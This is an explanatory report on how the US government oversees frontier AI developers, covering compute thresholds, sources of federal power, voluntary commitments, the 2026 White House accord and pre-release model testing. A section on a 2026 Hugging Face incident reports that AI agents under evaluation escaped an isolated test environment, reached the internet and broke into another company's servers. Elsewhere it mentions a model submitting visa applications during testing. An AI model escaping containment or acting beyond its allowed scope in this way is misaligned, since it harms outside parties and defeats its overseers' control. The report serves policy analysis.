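# Government oversight of frontier AI developers in the United States: the options tried and proposed

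## Frontier AI developers and the powers a government has over them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without help. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and there are few of them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Donald Trump in September 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent also train leading models, but American law reaches them only where they do business with Americans or seek American chips.

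"Frontier" has no settled legal meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) groups the definitions in use into those based on capability relative to today's best models, those based on capability together with danger to the public, and those based on the computing power used in training. A definition based on relative capability shifts as models improve, without the amendment needed to change a number in a statute.

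By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Several bills were circulating, some with Republican sponsors, but the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas would become law.

### Why the developers are hard to oversee

Officials know much less about a frontier model than the company that trained it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, found that the industry had no common disclosure norms and disclosed little about basic matters such as training data, safety practices and pre-release testing. The gap may be widening. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because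 it is harder to understand why they behave as they do.

The frontier also moves quickly. Bommasani and colleagues listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the frontier models of March 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and preparing a successor called Astra. A bill can easily take that long to become law. Frontier capabilities also spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, it takes less than a year for them to become widely available in models that run on a personal computer. A rule that binds five companies may therefore contain a given capability only temporarily.

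Some of the danger arises before a company sells anything. Developers train, test and use models internally, sometimes with weaker safeguards than their customers get. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a physical reason to focus on this stage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a single cluster of a few chips. Since anyone with access can copy the model file, an inspector could hardly prove afterwards that every copy was gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development, but the difference between training and running a model matters for milder policies too.

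### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a danger of this internal kind affected an outside company. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps on a computer, inside isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal software service into a message board, reached the internet through it, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

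The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the records at OpenAI's request. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

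The dates matter most for oversight. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board in late May. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20, and it disclosed the connection publicly on July 21.

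Whether the agents went "rogue" is disputed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that they had done what they were asked to do, by cheating. The risk to Hugging Face's servers was the same either way. A law that applied only to models on sale would not have covered the model mainly responsible, and a duty to report known incidents would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in until it understood what had happened.

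In February 2026, before the incident, 63% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was moving too fast, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a September poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 4 in 10 trusted neither party to handle the subject. But a survey of 2,051 adults the same month, which CBS News published as *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that very few wanted AI stopped altogether, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

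### Compute thresholds

A law on frontier models has to identify which models it covers, preferably before they are trained. Legislators would prefer to regulate models by their capabilities, but developers often learn these only after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments turned to computing power, or compute, as a proxy. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law applies. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

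Suppose that each chip in a data centre performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second. The threshold then comes to

10^26 / (4 x 10^14) = 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds.

With the work split among 30,000 chips, each would run for about 8.3 million seconds, or roughly 96 days. Twice as many chips would finish in 48 days if they worked together equally well.

The word "useful" matters because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another. NVIDIA rates its H100 chip at a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, so the rate in the example is about 40% of the peak. Newer chips have higher peaks but do not necessarily perform more useful operations a second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records an average of 18% of a peak of 2,250 trillion during the main training phase, which is also about 4 x 10^14 operations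 a second.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training text. The same report uses a standard approximation that training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses at that step) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion active parameters would need 6 x 10^12 operations per token and would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Much of the threshold's appeal is that companies can do this calculation before training begins, so they know in advance whether the law will cover them, and small firms know that it will not.

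Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and it is getting worse. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even at the 3-fold rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train one year would take about 3.3 x 10^25 the next, so an equally capable model would fall below the threshold.

Developers also spend compute on training a model further for particular tasks after its initial training on text, and on letting the finished model work longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor because the company had concentrated on this later training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations nor the one in President Joe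 Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, counted compute spent running a model. In its hypothetical example, a capability that would need 10^26 operations of training needs only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts at each problem. With that reduction, the developer in the example above would need 300 chips instead of 30,000.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as chips get cheaper, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of them or keep raising the threshold. Raising it increases the number of efficient models that it misses. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look, and letting officials change the measure as well as the number. They also warn against letting each company decide for itself whether it is covered. An earlier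 New York law on AI did this, and few companies found that it applied to them.

### Where federal power comes from

The strongest source of government power over developers is a statute, an act of Congress. Congress can use one to impose duties on private companies, create an agency to enforce them, pay for its staff and set penalties, but the Constitution limits what Congress may demand. For instance, requiring companies to disclose information raises a free-speech question, and Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to publish plain facts than a duty to publish opinions.

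An executive order is much quicker than legislation. It is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and it can tell agencies what to study, what to buy and how to use the powers they already have. Without a statute, an order cannot require private companies to obtain a licence, fine those that lack one, spend money that Congress has not appropriated, or override state law. In 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. A later president can also revoke an order. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which contained the 10^26 threshold, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

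Presidents therefore look for powers they can use in older statutes. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends listed goods, software or technology abroad, or shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. These requirements can take effect immediately, and violating them can be a crime. But they do not ordinarily stop an American company from training and running a model in the United States with American staff.

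The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others, direct scarce materials, finance production and collect information from industry. Biden's executive order on AI relied on it to require developers to report large training runs. It is doubtful that the act would support an order to stop training, since Congress wrote it to promote production. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

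The government can also bargain with developers. As a customer, it can write conditions into a contract, such as access for its testers or limits on use, but a developer can refuse them by giving up the contract. Owning shares gives the government more power, including a vote and possibly a board seat, though a small stake lets it only influence the company, not command it. Taking over a whole company against its will is nationalization, which after *Youngstown* requires authority from Congress and, under the Fifth Amendment, fair payment to the owners.

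States can pass their own AI laws until federal law displaces, or preempts, them. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can specify in a statute how far it preempts state law, and courts sometimes infer preemption where Congress has not specified it. Stricter state laws survive if the federal statute sets a floor but not if it sets a ceiling, even if the federal rule is weak. Lawmakers had not settled that choice for frontier AI by December 2026, and it divides them as sharply as the content of any safety rule.

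### Acting before harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone gets hurt, such as licensing, compulsory tests before release and limits on the size of a training run. Others apply afterwards, when a court awards damages or a prosecutor investigates. The Hugging Face incident led to the second kind of response. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, about six weeks after the break-in.

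Officials who act before a model has caused harm must guess which models are dangerous, and if they guess badly they hold up harmless products or approve harmful ones. They know more if they wait until harm has occurred. Bommasani and colleagues make this case for incident reporting, which lets regulators learn of dangers that nobody thought to list in advance, though they concede that companies in other industries often fail to report even when the law requires it. But by the time officials act, money may not repair the damage, or the company may not have enough to pay for it. The prospect of paying large damages does make a careful company more careful beforehand, so liability works partly in advance. It works less well on a company that does not know what its models are doing, as was the case at OpenAI for a week in July.

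### Five questions for any form of oversight

The policies Americans have tried or proposed differ too much to compare on a single scale, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. What does the government learn? A published safety plan describes what a company means to do. It would not have told an official about the alert of June 27.
2. What can the government compel? Powers run from demanding a document to stopping a training run, and an agency may hold one without the other.
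3. Who pays? Disclosure costs a developer little where it already keeps the information. Reading it costs the government more: Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate in the billions of dollars, over ten years, for the federal cybersecurity agency to administer and review compulsory incident reports.
4. How fast is it, and how durable? A president can sign an order in an afternoon and a successor can revoke it as quickly, while a statute may take years to pass and is just as hard to repeal.
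5. How could officials or companies abuse it? An official who can block a model can also punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor. A company can lobby for rules that only large firms can afford, or bury a regulator in documents that reveal little.

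## The White House accord and other voluntary promises

The lightest form of oversight is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no regulator or court can enforce as a legal duty in itself. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight such promises to the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

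### The promises of 2023

Two of the eight promises concerned product safety: companies would attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and share what they learned about dangers with governments and one another. Two more, on security, were to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four, meant to earn public trust, were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

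Companies said they would keep these promises until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then released. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model, presumably because few of the new signatories were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4.

The White House set up no way of checking whether anyone complied. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the promises' wording. For instance, they turned the promise on risks to society into four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which required 480 decisions.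 For each decision, two researchers separately looked for evidence in material that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and the company got the point only if the evidence was there. The two researchers agreed on 363 decisions, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Cohere scored between 43% and 53%, five others scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) test their models.

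These scores measure what companies published, not what they did. Only the promise on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no sound or image models, so they had nothing to mark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

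The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. Their firmest finding is that the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises, more than a year after most had signed. They recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the kind of company that makes them, and come with evidence that outsiders can verify, such as a public report six months after signing.

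OpenAI, the top scorer, took a week in July 2026 to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. None of the 30 indicators covered how a company contains a model while testing it.

### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence," the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both of their companies had signed the White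 House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023.

The industry itself seems to have written the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), citing an unnamed source, traces it to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the two discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the main companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives before the meeting with Trump.

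The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four "layers" of oversight that each company is to have:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
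2. An internal team. This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. The committee oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

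The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

This is a clear improvement on 2023 in one respect, because the controls apply during training and so should cover an unreleased research model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The board committee also addresses a real weakness at OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who had received those warnings could have overruled the executives. But reports under the accord go to the board, and no layer gives a government official, or a company in Hugging Face's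 position, a right to see them.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the accord states no penalty for breaking it.

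Under the "as intended" standard, an auditor checks whether a company's controls do what the company meant them to do. Weak controls would therefore pass if they worked as designed.

### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump followed the accord with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

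Its leaders had already told companies to report and fix any "rogue" behaviour by their models at once. They did so because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The leaders warned that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". However, the October 15 meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. One of the vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches and hacks. This would fill part of the gap in the accord, but without a statute it depends on companies choosing to report.

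On December 3, the task force met the signatories and set dates for the four layers. The White House used stronger language for some steps than for others (CNA, 2026).

| Step | Date | How firmly the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
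| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | "committed" |
| Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | January 31, 2027 | "will aim" |

The weaker wording applies only to the board committee, which is the one layer with authority over a company's management. The dates are also in an odd order, since companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to exist. None of the four steps is a completed audit, so a company could meet every deadline without an outsider having examined any of its models.

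Still, the accord's deadlines make it easier to check than the 2023 promises. By February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

### What could make a promise bite

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose customers, staff or public goodwill, even if no statute requires it to keep the promise. This pressure works only where outsiders can see what the company does. In the scores that Wang and colleagues compiled, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only five had published anything that earned a point on protecting model weights.

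Investors have more leverage, because a company that sells shares to the public can be sued over false statements to buyers. A promise repeated in a share prospectus carries some legal risk, which companies manage by including warnings. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters reporting that Basu cites. Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid the danger, but it does not reduce the danger. Investors may also want a company to move faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would delay selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he did not expect public shareholders to make those decisions easier.

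Deception law comes closest to making a promise enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used it against companies that broke voluntary promises. In 2012 the agency put Facebook, now Meta, under an order for breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook paid no fine then, since the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A frontier developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor would be taking a similar risk, though a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to prove false. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman now helps lead the task force that works with the signatories. He might therefore have to act against companies whose cooperation he needs.

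Finally, a government can turn a promise into a rule. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described Biden's 2023 executive order as having built on the companies' commitments. The order's requirement to report large training runs lasted less than 15 months. The commitments outlasted it, and nobody formally withdrew them because they required too little to be worth repealing.

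### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

The best test of these pressures is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise that became hard to keep. The policy, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The policy affected the company's decisions for a time. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stricter limits on help with weapons because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds.

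In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the federal government had shifted its focus from safety rules to competitiveness. Finally, it said that a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against theft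 by foreign states.

These reasons are serious, because a pause by one company gives the public little protection if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a few months later. But anyone could have made the same argument in 2023, and a pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage.

Outside pressure did not stop the change. Anthropic took some criticism, but investors had evidently not abandoned the company, since its prospectus seven months later laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Deception law offered little help, because a company that openly changes its policy for the future has not misled anyone about it. No federal rule had replaced the pledge.

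### Speed and flexibility against independence

Probably the best argument for the accord is that a shared promise could in principle solve Anthropic's problem, since a company gives up less by being careful if its competitors have promised to be careful too. But the accord never commits any company to pause, and it does not bind Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

Its supporters can also point to speed. The companies went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, while Congress had not passed a comprehensive law in the three years since the first White House promises. A voluntary text is also easy to revise as models change. Wang and colleagues, who are critical of the 2023 promises, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. The accord also creates no approval step that could hold up an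 American model while a Chinese competitor released its own. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

The burden is light partly because little in the accord is new. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

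The December deadlines do least to answer the objection that companies choose and pay their own evaluators. An evaluator that wants to keep a client has a reason to write a lenient report, and a company that dislikes one evaluator can hire another. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but financial auditing has protections that the accord lacks. Federal law requires the audit, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and investors can sue over false accounts.

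## Government testing of models before release

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own outside examiner. Government testers are not paid by the company, but they need access to its models. The Biden administration first required developers to report on their largest training runs. Since that rule ended, the federal government has relied on agreements with individual companies and, from June 2026, on a voluntary review before release.

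### The reporting rule of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Each report had to cover the company's training plans, its protection of the training process and the model weights, and the model's results in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

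The order did not let officials test a model themselves or hold up its release. Developers did the testing and sent in the results.

The legal basis was section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department had long used to survey manufacturers and check whether American industry could meet military needs. The administration reasoned that frontier models were becoming part of the country's industrial base, so officials needed to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and secure. Republican critics objected that Congress had passed the act to secure production, not to supervise software, and no court settled the question.

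In January 2024, the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the Commerce Department, including on their safety tests. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. The public did not learn what companies had disclosed, partly because the act protects information that they submit in confidence. Companies may have had little to report about finished models. For example, Meta put the training compute of its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, at 3.8 x 10^25 operations, well below the reporting threshold of 10^26. The reporting requirement was probably most useful for planned training runs, which outsiders could not see.

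Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation ended the duty to report and left the proposed rule without an order to support it. It did not end Commerce's existing testing agreements, because the companies had entered into them voluntarily.

### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude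 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The institute's work stayed largely the same, and it continued to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their own agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan.

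The 2026 agreements let CAISI test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to write malicious code in a test may still write it for someone who gets around the refusal. CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

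The agreements give CAISI access to models but no authority over their release, and no statute lets it block a model that performs poorly in testing. It also cannot demand a model from a company that has not agreed to supply one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Companies can also stop cooperating. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

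### The security case for early access

The administration opposed this kind of scrutiny when it took office, but changed course in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee describes models that can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human input.

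If a company gives everyone access at once to a model that can find software flaws, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Early access gives defenders a head start. Anthropic had already tried this by sharing Mythos with about 50 organisations so that they could find and patch flaws. Officials also want to know what a model could do for foreign militaries. Reuters describes the aim as identifying threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the tools are in wide use.

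Restricting access makes defenders outside the chosen group wait. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this keeps the best tools from the cyber defenders who need them. How much the delay matters depends on who can repair the flaw. A few companies can repair a popular browser or operating system for everyone, so a short list of partners may be enough. Such a list helps much less with a hospital's badly configured network, which only the hospital or its contractors can repair.

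Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that some officials wanted the government to see new models before release without being able to block them. Trump ordered broadly that, after a dispute over how long the government should have the models before release.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump was due to sign a first version of the executive order on May 21, 2026, but he cancelled hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). On June 2 he privately signed a shorter version. It gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government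 Review of AI Models*.

The order's text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). For a developer that takes part, the review works as follows:

1. The developer approaches the government while a model is still under development and asks whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". Nothing in the order obliges it to ask.
2. Officials assess the model against a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the group that develops the benchmark and sets the threshold.
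3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is above the threshold, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

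The 30 days therefore run before the release to partners, not before the public release. A developer that uses all 30 days and then gives its partners two weeks must have a finished model 44 days before the public launch. The order sets no limit on the partners' stage and does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming.

A separate part of the order addresses the software flaws that such models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws to avoid duplicate work, checks that each flaw is real, decides which repairs are most urgent and helps distribute them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

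The benchmark measures what a model can do, so efficiency does not exempt a model from it, as it could under the 2023 rule. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology. Because the threshold is secret, companies also cannot calculate in advance whether it will apply to them.

The order also does not fit models that a company never plans to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because they have no release date from which to count back 30 days.

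Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or other approval for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for licensing, but the clause does not ban licensing, and another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under existing law. A company could not enforce the clause in court, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

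### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 in June, before the agencies had finished designing the framework for reviews, which was due by August 1. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

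OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. It did not name the partners.

CAISI then ran more tests, while technical experts from OpenAI stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*, July 8, 2026). OpenAI set the public release for July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

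The White House denied that it had cleared anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its delay as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. That month the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had withdrawn both models.

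A thirteen-day wait is easy to justify if the tests found something, but the public has no way of knowing whether they did. OpenAI had said the model did not cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

The review also concerned what customers might do with the model, not how OpenAI contained its models during testing. OpenAI's security tool raised its alert about the agents a day after the preview began, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked a few days after the wide release.

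### A framework that only participants can read

A White House official said in early August that the administration had finished the framework by its deadline, but would not say what was in it. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework, which outsiders had expected to see. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

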